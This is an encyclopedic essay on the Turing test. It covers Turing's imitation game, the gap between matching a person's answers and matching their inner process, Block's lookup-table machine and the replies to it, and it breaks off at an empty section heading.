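# The Turing test as a measure of human-like conversation, and what it cannot show about inner workings

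## What Turing's game asks and what a pass records

The Turing test is a test for machines in which a person holds a typed conversation with hidden partners and tries to work out which of them is human. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as a substitute for the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. He called it the imitation game. People have argued ever since about whether a machine could pass and what a pass would mean. Its meaning is hard to settle because the questioner sees only the words, not what produced them.

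### The game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a game for three people. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit in one room, and an interrogator (C), of either sex, sits in another. C knows the two only as X and Y and must work out which is the man and which is the woman by asking them questions. The man tries to make C get it wrong, so he might claim to have strands nine inches long if C asks about the length of his hair. The woman tries to help C, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. She can add that she is the woman and that C should ignore the other player, but the man can say the same thing. All answers are written, ideally sent by teleprinter, so that C can't identify the players by their voices.

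A machine then takes the man's part. Turing asked whether C, now usually called the judge, would decide wrongly as often in this game as in the one between a man and a woman, so the machine is compared with a human deceiver. Turing's own terms for the hidden players included "witnesses".

Some scholars read Turing's game literally, so that the machine has to pass for a woman. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the rest of Turing's paper and his other writings of the time strongly favour the usual reading, in which the machine tries to pass for a human of either sex.

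Turing's sample questions cover poetry, chess and arithmetic. Asked for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the witness declines, saying it never could write poetry. Given a chess problem, it finds a mating move after 15 seconds. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, it takes about 30 seconds and answers 105621 instead of 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but later in the paper he explains that a machine programmed for the game would get sums wrong on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

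According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing also described a chess-only game in 1948 and, in a 1952 BBC radio discussion, a format in which each member of a jury questions one hidden player at a time. He saw a weakness in the jury format, which was that jurors afraid of embarrassment might answer "machine" every time without thinking.

### The test and the forecast

Turing believed that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. This means judges would mistake the machine for the human in at least 30 per cent of games. Random guessing between the two witnesses would be wrong 50 per cent of the time, so a machine could fulfil the forecast even if judges did clearly better than chance.

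The Stanford Encyclopedia treats the percentage, the time limit and the number of exchanges as adjustable settings of the test, which Turing fixed only for his prediction. It also separates the claim that doing well in the game is good evidence of intelligence from the claim that a computer could do well. Turing's prediction concerns only the second claim, so its success or failure would not show whether the game is a good test.

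Turing never specified how long a game should last or how many games a machine must play, and his scoring was vague enough that writers now use three different rules. Some count a machine as passing if it fools the judge in at least 30 per cent of games, the figure in Turing's forecast. Others require it to do better than chance at convincing the judge that it is the human. Others require it to fool the judge as often as a man posing as a woman does in Turing's original game. Suppose that men posing as women fool the judge in 40 games out of 100. A machine that fools the judge in 35 then passes by the first rule and fails by the other two. The word "pass" therefore needs a definition wherever it appears. In the general sense, it means that judges cannot reliably pick out the human. Language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, have since achieved this in five-minute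 games.

### A judge who cannot look inside

Turing wanted the typed channel to draw "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities" of a person. He saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial skin. In the 1952 discussion he said more bluntly that it was of no interest here that the brain "has the consistency of cold porridge". The editor of *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), one of Turing's radio talks, highlights this remark.

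Turing meant the game to hide both the player's body and its mechanism, the internal steps and stored information that turn a question into an answer. He wanted to allow every engineering technique, including one that produced, largely by experiment, a working machine whose "manner of operation cannot be satisfactorily described by its constructors". He then restricted the game to digital computers, partly because "every technique" would let in a human being grown from a single cell, which nobody would count as building a thinking machine. The restriction did not exclude any machine merely because its builders could not explain it. Near the end of the paper he proposed to produce a good player by writing a simple "child" program and educating it, and he expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

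He also argued that some differences of mechanism could never show in the game. A digital computer jumps between distinct states, whereas in the nervous system a small change in the size of one nerve impulse can make a large difference to the next. Turing accepted that the two must differ but replied that the judge could not exploit this. His example was the differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities and so gives slightly inexact results. A digital computer cannot predict exactly what the analyser will type when asked for the value of π. But it can pick at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06, and a judge would then find it very difficult to tell the two apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia reasonably objects that someone who holds that real thought needs a continuous mechanism will accept everything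 Turing says about the judge and conclude that the test is no good.

Turing considered whether the game is unfair to machines. A man who tried to pass for a machine would fail at once because his arithmetic would be slow and inaccurate. A machine might likewise fail to pass for a man, yet still do something that deserves to be called thinking, even if it is "very different from what a man does". Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but answered that if somebody can nevertheless build a machine that plays the game satisfactorily, "we need not be troubled by this objection".

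That answer is sound for the worry he was addressing, which concerns machines that fail. A machine might think in a way unlike ours, be very bad at small talk, and lose. Turing concedes that the game would not detect its thinking. In the terms of the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he treated doing well as a sufficient condition of thinking but not a necessary one. The game's unfairness to machines is therefore no objection to counting a machine that does well as thinking.

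The opposite worry is that a machine could pass while working very differently from a person. Turing's reply gives no reason to think that such a machine is impossible, or that a pass would reveal the difference. He does not count the difference against the machine, and most of the later argument is about whether he was right.

### Same answers, different steps

Philosophers of psychology had the same problem with animals and people that Turing's judge has with machines. In his 1960s essay *Explanations in Psychology*, Jerry Fodor pointed out that two indistinguishable movements may come from quite different physiological mechanisms, and so from different psychological processes. He went on to distinguish "weak" from "strong" equivalence between a machine simulation and the thing it simulates. Rosenberg and Mackintosh (1973) discussed this distinction in *On Fodor's Distinction Between Strong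 and Weak Equivalence in Machine Simulation*, and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used the same terms in 1984.

Two systems have *input–output equivalence* if they give the same answers to the same questions, by whatever steps. They have *process equivalence* if they also reach those answers by the same kind of steps. Dawson (2022) explains in *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* that Pylyshyn's strong equivalence is stricter still, because the two systems must run the same procedure and build it from the same basic operations.

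Multiplication gives a small example. Two people multiply 13 by 24, and both write down 312. One uses long multiplication. The other repeatedly halves the left-hand number, ignoring remainders, while doubling the right-hand one, then crosses out every row with an even number on the left and adds up what remains on the right. (This works because 13 is 1 + 4 + 8, so 13 × 24 is one 24, plus four of them, plus eight of them.)

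| | Long multiplication | Halving and doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 13 × 4 = 52; 13 × 20 = 260 | 13 and 24; 6 and 48 (crossed out); 3 and 96; 1 and 192 |
| Last step | 52 + 260 = 312 | 24 + 96 + 192 = 312 |
| A likely slip | Writing 26 for 260, which gives 78 | Failing to cross out 48, which gives 360 |

If both people work correctly, no list of products, however long, will show which method each one uses. Their mistakes might, since a wrong answer of 78 points to one method and a wrong answer of 360 to the other. Their timing might too. Halving and doubling requires no addition for 16 × 24, because only the last row survives, but requires adding four numbers for 15 × 24. The two problems are about equally hard by long multiplication, so someone who is regularly much quicker with 16 than with 15 is probably halving and doubling.

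Psychologists use response times to distinguish mental processes that give the same answers. In a 1960s experiment that Dawson describes, Saul Sternberg had people memorise a short list and then say whether a given item was on it. A person checking the list item by item could stop at a match or continue to the end, and the yes-or-no answers would be identical. But if the search stops at a match, each extra item on the list should add only half as much time to a "yes" as to a "no", because on average the search finds its target halfway through. Sternberg found response times that fitted a search that continues to the end of the list even after a match.

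Sternberg's volunteers, though, had no reason to disguise how long they took. Delays and mistakes are useful evidence about processing when they are its unintended by-products, but in Turing's game, faking them can help a machine pass. A computer can find 312 in a microsecond by some third method, wait twenty seconds before answering, and occasionally type 78 instead.

A pass records outward similarity, visible in the transcript, on the questions the judge happened to ask. This also falls short of full input–output equivalence. The judge asks a limited number of questions and considers whether the answers could have come from some person, not whether they match those a particular person would have given.

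Testing whether a machine works like a person on the inside therefore requires a different test. In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, Harnad ranks the possible tests by level. T2 is the typed version, which he compares to having a pen-pal. T3 requires a robot to match everything a person can do with senses and limbs. T4 is the first level that requires internal function to match as well.

### From the transcript to the mechanism

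The pieces so far fit together into an argument about what a pass leaves unknown.

1. The judge's verdict depends only on the transcript. *(Hardly disputed.)*
2. Different mechanisms can produce the same transcript. *(Accepted in principle; disputed for long conversations in practice.)*
3. So the verdict cannot choose between the mechanisms that would have produced that transcript. *(Follows from 1 and 2; how much it matters is disputed.)*
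4. A machine's mechanism came about in a different way from a person's. *(Accepted as history; its importance is disputed.)*
5. So the machine's mechanism may be unfamiliar, that is, unlike the one at work in people.

The verdict rests on the transcript almost by design, if "transcript" includes the visible pauses as well as the words. Judges' own ideas about what machines can do also affect the verdict, but those ideas are not further information about the witness.

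The multiplication example shows that different mechanisms can produce the same transcript. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, a paper on how to test computational theories of the mind, contains a stronger claim: if one algorithm computes a given set of outputs, then indefinitely many do, and behaviour cannot decide between them. This is right in principle if "behaviour" means only the outputs. The remaining dispute is about which methods are feasible. There are many easy ways to do short sums, but there may be very few ways to sustain an hour of unrestricted conversation with a suspicious judge, and the ones that fit inside a real computer may all have a good deal in common with human thought. Some theorists argue, for instance, that no real machine could pass by looking up stored replies in a giant table.

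How much a transcript can show about the mechanism behind it also depends on which mechanisms are feasible. A transcript can rule out many mechanisms and make some of the rest far more probable than others, even if it cannot single out one. As Turing reminded his critics, we also have to judge other people's minds from their behavior, and we manage. Still, inferring a program's procedure from its answers can be very hard, even when the program is tiny. Turing had set one up on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its response to an untried number.

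Engineers build machines, while people are born and grow up, but it is less clear what follows from this difference. Turing's plan for a child machine was meant to narrow the gap by educating the machine much like a child, and a language model learns from text that people wrote. Different histories can also lead to the same method. For example, two pupils with different teachers and textbooks may both use long multiplication.

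One reason to assume that other people work as we do is that they share our biology and much of our upbringing. A machine's different origin removes that reason, but it does not show that the machine works differently. Showing that would take evidence about the particular machine, from cleverer questions or from an examination of its insides. We can therefore conclude only that its workings may be unfamiliar. Unfamiliar workings would not rule out thinking, since Turing had already allowed that a machine might do something very different from what a person does and still be described as thinking.

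## The case that conversation is good evidence of thought

In a 1949 lecture, the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he would not agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine could write a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. It would also have to "know that it had written it". A machine that merely signalled pleasure or grief would not count, because that was "an easy contrivance". Turing took this as a denial that his test was valid, and later defenders of the test have built on his reply.

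### Other minds and oral examinations

Turing argued that if we can be sure a machine thinks only by being the machine, the same is true of a person. This is solipsism, the view that a person can be certain of no mind except their own. Turing admitted that it might be "the most logical view to hold", but said that it makes communication difficult. A will believe that A thinks and B does not, while B believes the reverse. Instead of arguing about this, people usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". We can't observe other people's thoughts directly, so we rely on what they say and do.

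Turing could answer Jefferson without proving that machines think. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads him, he wanted agreement only that we might have as much reason to believe that a machine thinks as that another person does. He did not deny that consciousness is mysterious, but he doubted that we must solve the mystery before we can say whether a machine would do well in the imitation game.

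He then pointed out that examiners already play a version of the game. In a viva, or oral examination, they question a single candidate to discover whether the candidate really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". Turing imagined a viva for a machine that has written a sonnet beginning with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Asked whether Mr Pickwick reminds it of Christmas, the machine says "in a way". The examiner replies that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick probably wouldn't mind the comparison. The machine doubts that the examiner is serious, since "a winter's day" means a typical one and not a special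 one like Christmas.

The exchange is convincing because the examiner chooses each question after hearing the last answer. Someone who had memorised the sonnet and a commentary might have a remark ready about the metre, but probably not one about Mr Pickwick. Turing guessed that Jefferson's phrase "an easy contrivance" referred to something like a machine that plays a recording of a person reading a sonnet. He did not think Jefferson would use it to describe a machine that could keep giving answers as good as these.

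### Four claims about a pass

People who side with Turing make different claims about a pass, and often run them together:

- Passing the test is what thinking consists in.
- Passing is strong evidence of thinking, but the evidence could mislead.
- Passing is so difficult that a machine is unlikely to manage it without real ability.
- Whether a machine thinks depends partly on how people respond to it.

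Defining thinking as passing the test is a form of operationalism, which defines a property by the procedure for measuring it. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), objected that this makes the measuring instrument infallible by definition. We could then no longer sensibly ask whether a machine that passed is really intelligent, or whether one that failed did so for some irrelevant reason. Yet both questions make sense, because a gullible judge might accept a mindless program, and a sharp one might recognize a thinking machine as a machine by its "machinish" style. Turing himself wasn't offering a definition. In the 1952 radio discussion he said he didn't want to give one, and that if he had to, he could probably say only that thinking was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, cites this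 remark against reading the test as a definition.

James Moor treated passing the Turing test as evidence of thought. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications*, quotes the central passage of Moor's *An analysis of the turing test* (1976). Moor argued that we credit other people with thought because doing so helps us explain what they do, and that this explanation assumes they process information internally. He saw no reason why we could not learn about a computer's thinking in the same way. Moor (2001), in *The Status and Future of the Turing Test*, again defended the test as inductive, so new evidence can overturn the conclusion. For example, we would have to reassess if we learned that a hidden person had been operating the machine by remote control.

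How strong the evidence is depends on how often an unthinking machine would pass. The standard rule for updating a belief is:

odds after a pass = odds before × (chance that a thinking machine passes ÷ chance that an unthinking machine passes)

Suppose we start by giving a machine a 10 per cent chance of being able to think (odds of 1 to 9), and suppose that thinking machines pass the test 80 per cent of the time. If unthinking machines pass only 10 per cent of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 8, to 8 to 9, or a probability of about 47 per cent. A second pass, with a different judge, raises the odds to 64 to 9, or 88 per cent. But if unthinking machines pass 40 per cent of the time, the first pass raises the probability only to 18 per cent. The second pass also adds much less if the same trick would fool both judges. This is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives most weight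 to success over many long games with skilled and varied participants.

Proudfoot objects that Moor's reading tells us only that success in the game indicates intelligence, not what intelligence is. But the same is true of any evidence. A doctor, for example, can treat a fever as a sign of infection without defining infection by it.

It is harder to say how much we can infer about the inner processes. In *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* (Hofstadter, 1981), Sandy, a philosophy student, compares the judge's questions to the particles that physicists scatter off a target to work out its structure. Chris, a physics student, replies that we can only hypothesise about structures that might account for the answers, and that physical systems are much simpler than minds. Chris's caution is reasonable, but it counts mainly against inferring a particular mechanism, since we might have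 good evidence that a machine thinks and still know little about how it does so.

In *Can Machines Think?*, a chapter from 1985, Daniel Dennett argued that the Turing test is very demanding because the judge can ask about any subject, which is a reason to expect few unthinking machines to pass. A judge might ask for a soup recipe, then whether it would suit a guest with no teeth, and then how to apologise to the guest for burning it. A program with a large stock of recipes could answer only the first question. Descartes had relied on the same range of possible questions three centuries earlier, when he held that no machine could give a fitting answer to whatever anyone said to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy infers that he would have accepted Turing's test as a good test of his own view that machines cannot think.

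Dennett thought Turing meant the test as "nothing more than a philosophical conversation-stopper", strong enough to satisfy the sternest sceptic. He rejected the charge that it is behaviouristic. In *Turing's Brainchild*, he wrote that whatever thinking is, we should be able to observe it through "its objective effects in the world". He compared the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which replaces a delicate judgement about whether the ball went in with an indisputable result.

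Dennett's argument depends on sampling. A judge has time for only a few questions and must assume that a machine able to handle those could have handled thousands of others. This assumption is reasonable if the questions are unpredictable and the judge follows up on the answers, but much weaker if the judge and the machine make small talk. His argument therefore supports trusting a pass in a demanding test far more than in an easy one.

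Proudfoot's own claim is stranger, and she bases it on Turing's 1948 report. Under the heading "Intelligence as an emotional concept", he said that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing's properties. One man might consider an object intelligent and a second might not, because the second had found out the rules of its behaviour. Turing next described his chess version of the game, in which a human operator works through a chess program with pencil and paper. He reported that the opponent gets a strong sense of "pitting one's wits against something alive".

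Proudfoot compares intelligence with colour. On one theory of colour, a thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. On her reading of Turing, a computer is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game. "Unrestricted" means that the judge can ask about anything, and "average" excludes experts on AI. Appearing intelligent is sufficient but not necessary, because Turing allowed that a thinking machine might fail. Her reading explains why Turing scored the judge's mistakes. A behaviourist, who thinks that intelligence is just a matter of behaving in certain ways, could have set the machine some tasks without deception or a human rival.

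Block had already called it "silly" to tie the nature of thought so closely to human judgement, because how easily we are fooled depends on how suspicious we are and how much we know about machines. The comparison with colour has another weakness. A tomato can look red to us without our mistaking it for something else, but a machine that passes seems intelligent because the judge takes it for a person. It is unclear whether the judge would still think it intelligent after learning the truth. Turing said in 1952 that once we can see cause and effect working themselves out in the brain, we regard it as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work" and no longer as thinking. This is more believable as a description of how observers react than as an account of what thinking is, since if thinking really depended on their reaction, a complete science of the brain might put an end to human thought.

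### Friendly and aggressive judges

In *Has AI Succeeded?* (January 2026), William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, applies to language models the idea that passing the test depends on the judge's response. He argues that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a system to be intelligent. He compares the test to a televised cooking competition, in which a judge who hates blue cheese may mark down a dish that other judges love. A system likewise passes because of how a judge responds to its output. How it produces that output is irrelevant to the verdict, just as we don't inspect people's neurons before calling them intelligent. Rapaport adds that he is "a cognitive scientist, not a behaviorist", and accepts that something inside has to produce the output.

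Rapaport takes from Dennett's 2023 memoir a contrast between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". In a friendly conversation, an ordinary person has a simple exchange with the system, perhaps only one, and doesn't distinguish it from an exchange with a human, either because they can't or because they don't care. Rapaport calls this judge credulous. In aggressive probing, the judge is an incredulous AI expert who runs a sophisticated experiment and can tell the system from a human, either by its language or because it lacks something that experts consider part of intelligence. The standard of comparison also changes, from ordinary people to an "ideally" intelligent human.

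Rapaport's contrast between credulous and incredulous judges is useful, but he defines them by their verdicts. The credulous judge passes the system and the incredulous judge fails it, so the contrast leaves out the expert who probes hard and still can't tell the system from a person. A pass from that expert would be the best evidence of thought. An ordinary person might also fail by comparison with an ideally intelligent one, so an expert's verdict that a system falls short of the ideal does not show that it is less intelligent than ordinary people.

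Rapaport's main worry is that most people judge in the friendly way without realising that they are judging. When he searched for the actor David Alan Grier, Google's AI overview described a comedian who was also an associate professor of science and technology policy. He was impressed until he checked and found two men of that name. Dennett had warned in 1985 that overestimating a system's comprehension was "a real social problem". Rapaport lists 18 requirements for human intelligence and thinks that language models lack many of them, including plans of their own and the initiative to act without a prompt. He expected parts of the list to go out of date, and they have, because agents built on language models now plan long tasks and can act unprompted.

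Rapaport also raises a difficulty for Turing's viva. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns in a translation, and it answered that the subject's first name, Vera, is female. Rapaport asked how Fortnow knew this was the real reason, and Fortnow conceded that there was "some circular reasoning here". ChatGPT could have made up a plausible story afterwards. People do this too. After surgery to separate their brain hemispheres, some patients confidently explain actions whose causes they don't know. The sonnet viva still works as a test of understanding, because a witness who explains why "a winter's day" is the wrong phrase has shown a grasp of metre and connotation, whether or not the explanation describes how the line came about.

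Rapaport's thesis is mostly practical. We have to decide how far to rely on these systems, whatever intelligence turns out to be and even if conversation is poor evidence of thought. His thesis therefore supports Turing's argument about other minds less than his talk of judging by output might suggest.

### What shared bodies add

We can reject solipsism without accepting Turing's test, although Turing offered Jefferson a choice between the two. We can believe in other people's minds because of what they say together with what we already know about them. Each of us knows from experience that our own sensible talk goes with thought, and other people are similar enough to us in biology and upbringing that the same is probably true of them. We don't have this background knowledge about a machine, only its talk. We assume a stranger on a train can think even before they speak, so conversation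 can't be our only reason for believing in other minds.

Pat, the biology student in Hofstadter's dialogue, makes this objection on the grounds that people all "sprang from DNA molecules" and share a deep biological history. Sandy calls this chauvinistic and asks whether Pat would sooner attribute thought to a shop mannequin than to a wonderfully programmed computer, since the mannequin looks more human. But the example misses Pat's point, because a mannequin looks human but doesn't share our biological history.

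Pat is right that common origin is evidence. A machine therefore starts with lower odds of thinking than a person, and we need stronger evidence from conversation to be equally confident that it thinks. Conversation might still provide it, as in the earlier calculation, where two passes raised the probability from 10 to 88 per cent. Whether it does depends on how easily an unthinking machine could pass, and training on human text may make passing easier.

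Michael Dummett thought that having a different internal mechanism from humans should not count against a speaker. In a 1976 passage that Block quotes, he imagined a Martian who learns a human language, and a robot that behaves "in just the ways that are essential to a language speaker". He said we could attribute implicit knowledge of the correct theory of meaning for the language to either "with as much right as to a human speaker", even if its internal mechanism were entirely different. A theory of meaning here sets out what speakers know when they understand a language. Their knowledge is implicit because they usually can't state it.

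Block reads Dummett as allowing processing to matter only so far as it affects what the speaker does or would do. This condition is demanding because it covers all the conversations the robot could have had as well as those it did have. Dummett's remark concerns what a robot deserves if it has the ability. We still need the kind of evidence that Moor and Dennett discuss to find out whether it does.

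Some philosophers make a similar point in defending functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever plays that role. Suppose we discover that our best friend and most valuable colleague has, in place of a brain, a network of tiny people who together simulate the organisation of a human mind. Block reports, in order to attack it, the functionalists' reply that this discovery should not make us think the friend lacks intelligence, because the difference affects nothing that the friend does or would do. It is hard to imagine deciding that the friend was never intelligent, since the jokes were still funny and the advice was still good.

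The example is effective against anyone who says that only things built like us can think. But we came to believe that the friend thinks over years of shared life, while assuming that the friend was an ordinary human being. It is easier to keep that belief than to form it about a known machine after five minutes of typing. Some discoveries about what is inside the friend should also change our minds. If a stranger had been supplying the friend's every remark by radio, as in Moor's case of remote control, we would credit the stranger with the jokes and the advice. Even Block, who thinks that inner processing matters, accepts that Martians with psychological mechanisms very different from ours could be intelligent. He denies only that every mechanism capable of producing the right conversation would be intelligent.

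## The case that it matters how the answers are produced

Block used one example to show that a mechanism could hold the right conversation without being intelligent. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else. He described a machine that would answer sensibly whatever anyone typed to it, but whose workings are so simple that hardly anybody would credit it with thought. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he named psychologism. If he is right, two systems could match in everything they do, and in everything they would have done under different questioning, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not at all.

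### Replacing the judge

Block began by strengthening the view he wanted to refute. One weakness was that judges can be gullible. ELIZA, a 1960s program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting keywords, fooled people in short conversations. Block therefore removed the judge from the definition of intelligence. He granted his opponents that a "sensible" reply could be defined without mentioning minds. Intelligence would then be a disposition to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including those nobody happens to make, so a program could no longer qualify by being lucky with its questions.

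He then replaced the disposition with a capacity. A paralysed person isn't disposed to reply to anything, and a clever prisoner may prefer to act stupid, but both could reply sensibly if their muscles or motives were different. This change protects the definition from the usual counterexamples to behaviourism. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had imagined people who feel pain but never show it, and a good actor can show pain without feeling any. It is much harder to imagine someone who pretends perfectly to be intelligent on every subject without being intelligent, because pretending that well seems to take intelligence.

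Block set out to refute the definition of intelligence as "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to any remarks. His machine would meet that definition without being intelligent, which had seemed impossible.

### A machine that looks up its replies

People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagined programmers who list them all and keep those in which the second party makes sense. To give the replies a consistent personality, the programmers write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A machine stores these conversations. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second line. When the judge replies, the machine picks a conversation that begins with the three lines typed so far and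 types its fourth line, and so on for the rest of the hour.

In a tidier version, the programmers write just one reply to each thing the judge could type, then one reply to each thing the judge could type next. The result is a tree, and a conversation is a path down it. Here is a tiny part of such a tree, three exchanges deep:

| What the judge has typed so far | Stored reply |
|---|---|
| Do you like soup? | Only my sister's. |
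| Do you like soup? / What's in it? | Leeks, mostly. |
| Do you like soup? / Are you a machine? | Not with these knees. |
| Do you like soup? / What's in it? / Who grows them? | My sister does. |
| Do you like soup? / Are you a machine? / Who grows them? | Nobody grows knees, dear. |

The question "Who grows them?" gets a different answer on each path only because the machine has gone down a different branch. Both answers fit, so the judge would naturally but wrongly think that the witness remembers the conversation and knows what "them" refers to.

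If the judge could choose between only two remarks at each turn, three exchanges would require 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 stored replies. With ten possible remarks, they would require 1,110. The full tree must cover everything that fits on the line, including gibberish. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, a later account, Ned Block suggests that an aunt who receives "xyxyxyxyxyxyxy!" might reply that her nephew had warned her about weird messages. The programmers only have to answer each string as an intelligent person would, without thinking up every clever question themselves. Block (2010) explained to a doubter on an online forum that some of the possible strings of letters will describe a laser, and others will describe a similar device that breaks the laws of physics.

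The computer scientist Drew McDermott argued in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013) that a lookup table would have to store pauses as well as words. If the program imitates a person called Aunt Bertha, it should take longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so each reply needs a list of the times at which to type its characters.

The idea is older than Block's paper. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, traces it to a 1956 volume edited by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy. They noted that a machine with "a complete set of arbitrarily chosen responses" to all possible inputs would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking, as they understood it, without matching our usual idea of thought. They believed that a definition of thinking must cover how the machine arrives at its responses.

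### Whose intelligence?

Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it exhibits belongs to its programmers. If it makes a good pun, one of them thought of that pun for that exact point in the conversation.

A two-way radio also produces sensible remarks that someone else thought of, but only because the person at the other end hears the questions. Block's programmers never hear the judge, and they could all be dead by the time of the test. The machine therefore has a capacity that the radio lacks, and it satisfies the definition.

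Block rejects the obvious objection that the intelligence of any program belongs to its programmers. If engineers build a machine that can learn and solve problems, he says, the intelligence it shows will be its own, just as our intelligence is ours even though our parents did so much to produce it. He objects to the lookup machine because it doesn't work anything out.

Block objects both that the machine's replies echo other people's thinking and that its processing is too simple. In a footnote, he considers an identical machine that came together by cosmic accident, with no programmers, and says it would be just as unintelligent. That machine's replies echo nobody, so only its simple processing can count against it. The argument for psychologism therefore rests on the objection about processing.

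### The size of the table

Block knew that the machine could never exist. He used the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them are meaningful. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences. Each sentence multiplies the number of possible conversations by 10¹⁵, so there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, hour-long conversations. Even six sentences, enough for three questions and three answers, allow 10⁹⁰ conversations, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The machine could not store them all even if it could fit a whole conversation on each atom.

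The tree is smaller because it stores only one reply to each remark, so only the judge's sentences multiply. If the judge contributes half of the 100 sentences, the tree ends in about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, and by the judge's sixth sentence it already has more branches than there are atoms in the observable universe. McDermott assumed the judge could type up to 500 characters at a time, using mostly the 10,000 most common words, and estimated about 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs for the first turn.

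Block replied that his argument needs only a machine that is logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and one coherent counterexample defeats such a claim. We could reject a definition of life that counted paper clips as alive without having a better definition ready. If intelligence is just the capacity to converse sensibly, an unintelligent thing with that capacity should be as impossible as a married bachelor, whatever the laws of physics. We can describe the lookup machine without contradiction, so the definition fails.

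Block's example is a good argument against the definition, but Turing never offered a definition. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, in a 2009 passage that McDermott quotes, reply that Turing needed his claim to be true only in the actual world. Block's machine can't exist, so it will never pass the test. His example shows only that a pass doesn't guarantee thought, and a pass can still be the kind of evidence Moor had in mind.

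Block tried to make the machine more feasible. He suggested that if matter were infinitely divisible, its tapes might fit inside a human head. Shieber answers that, according to modern physics, a region of space can hold only a limited amount of information, whether or not matter is divisible. Block also proposed shrinking the table by restricting the vocabulary, simulating someone who rambles, and adding tricks like ELIZA's.

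McDermott shows what such tricks involve. Suppose the judge says, "My name is Pradeep. Remember that." The pure tree needs one huge branch for Pradeep and an almost identical one for every other name. A programmer could merge these branches by saving the name in a labelled slot and inserting it when the judge asks for it. This saves a vast amount of storage, but the machine now keeps track of something it has been told. A single slot is far from being a mind, but to shrink the table enough to fit inside a real computer, a programmer would need similar devices for grammar, topic and inference, and would be doing research in artificial intelligence. We could no longer dismiss the result as a machine that only looks things up.

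### The chess player and the Martians

Our ordinary idea of intelligence already allows facts about how someone produced a performance to cancel the credit for it. Block used a chess story to make this point against the possible objection that he was inventing a new meaning for "intelligent", since we normally judge intelligence by performance. The philosopher Georges Rey told him the story was true. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with White in one game and Black in the other, and does brilliantly against both. When the first grandmaster moves, Jones makes the same move against the second, waits for the reply, and plays that reply against the first. The grandmasters are really playing each other. We stop admiring Jones's chess as soon as we learn this, although none of his moves has changed.

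Shieber adapts the story to the Turing test. A six-line program could take part in two tests at once and pass each judge's messages to the other. Both judges would find their witness lively, attentive and clearly human. But Jones and this program are more like the radio than the lookup machine, because they rely on people thinking elsewhere. An organiser can prevent this cheating by isolating the witness. The story supports Block's point about our concept of intelligence, but it gives no new reason to think that an isolated machine could pass without thinking.

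Block argued that psychologism doesn't require us to deny intelligence to anything unlike ourselves. Suppose we meet Martians who talk and act just as we do, and psychologists then discover that their minds work very differently from ours. Perhaps one species reasons directly with sentences of its everyday language, while the other first translates them into an inner code that makes logical relations explicit. Engineers could reasonably choose either design. Block wrote that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians had never been intelligent.

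Block therefore rules out at least one way of producing sensible talk, but he doesn't require a machine to use the same process as humans. Similarly, long multiplication and halving-and-doubling are both ways of working out 13 × 24, but a person who has only memorised "312" hasn't worked it out.

Block has little to say about the machines that anyone might actually build, which all fall between the toaster and the Martian. He suggests that intelligent processing needs a certain "richness", which may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem-solving, but he admits that he wishes he could say more. One clear example of an unintelligent machine is enough to refute a definition of intelligence, but it doesn't give us a standard for judging more complicated machines.

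### Is the fault in what the machine says?

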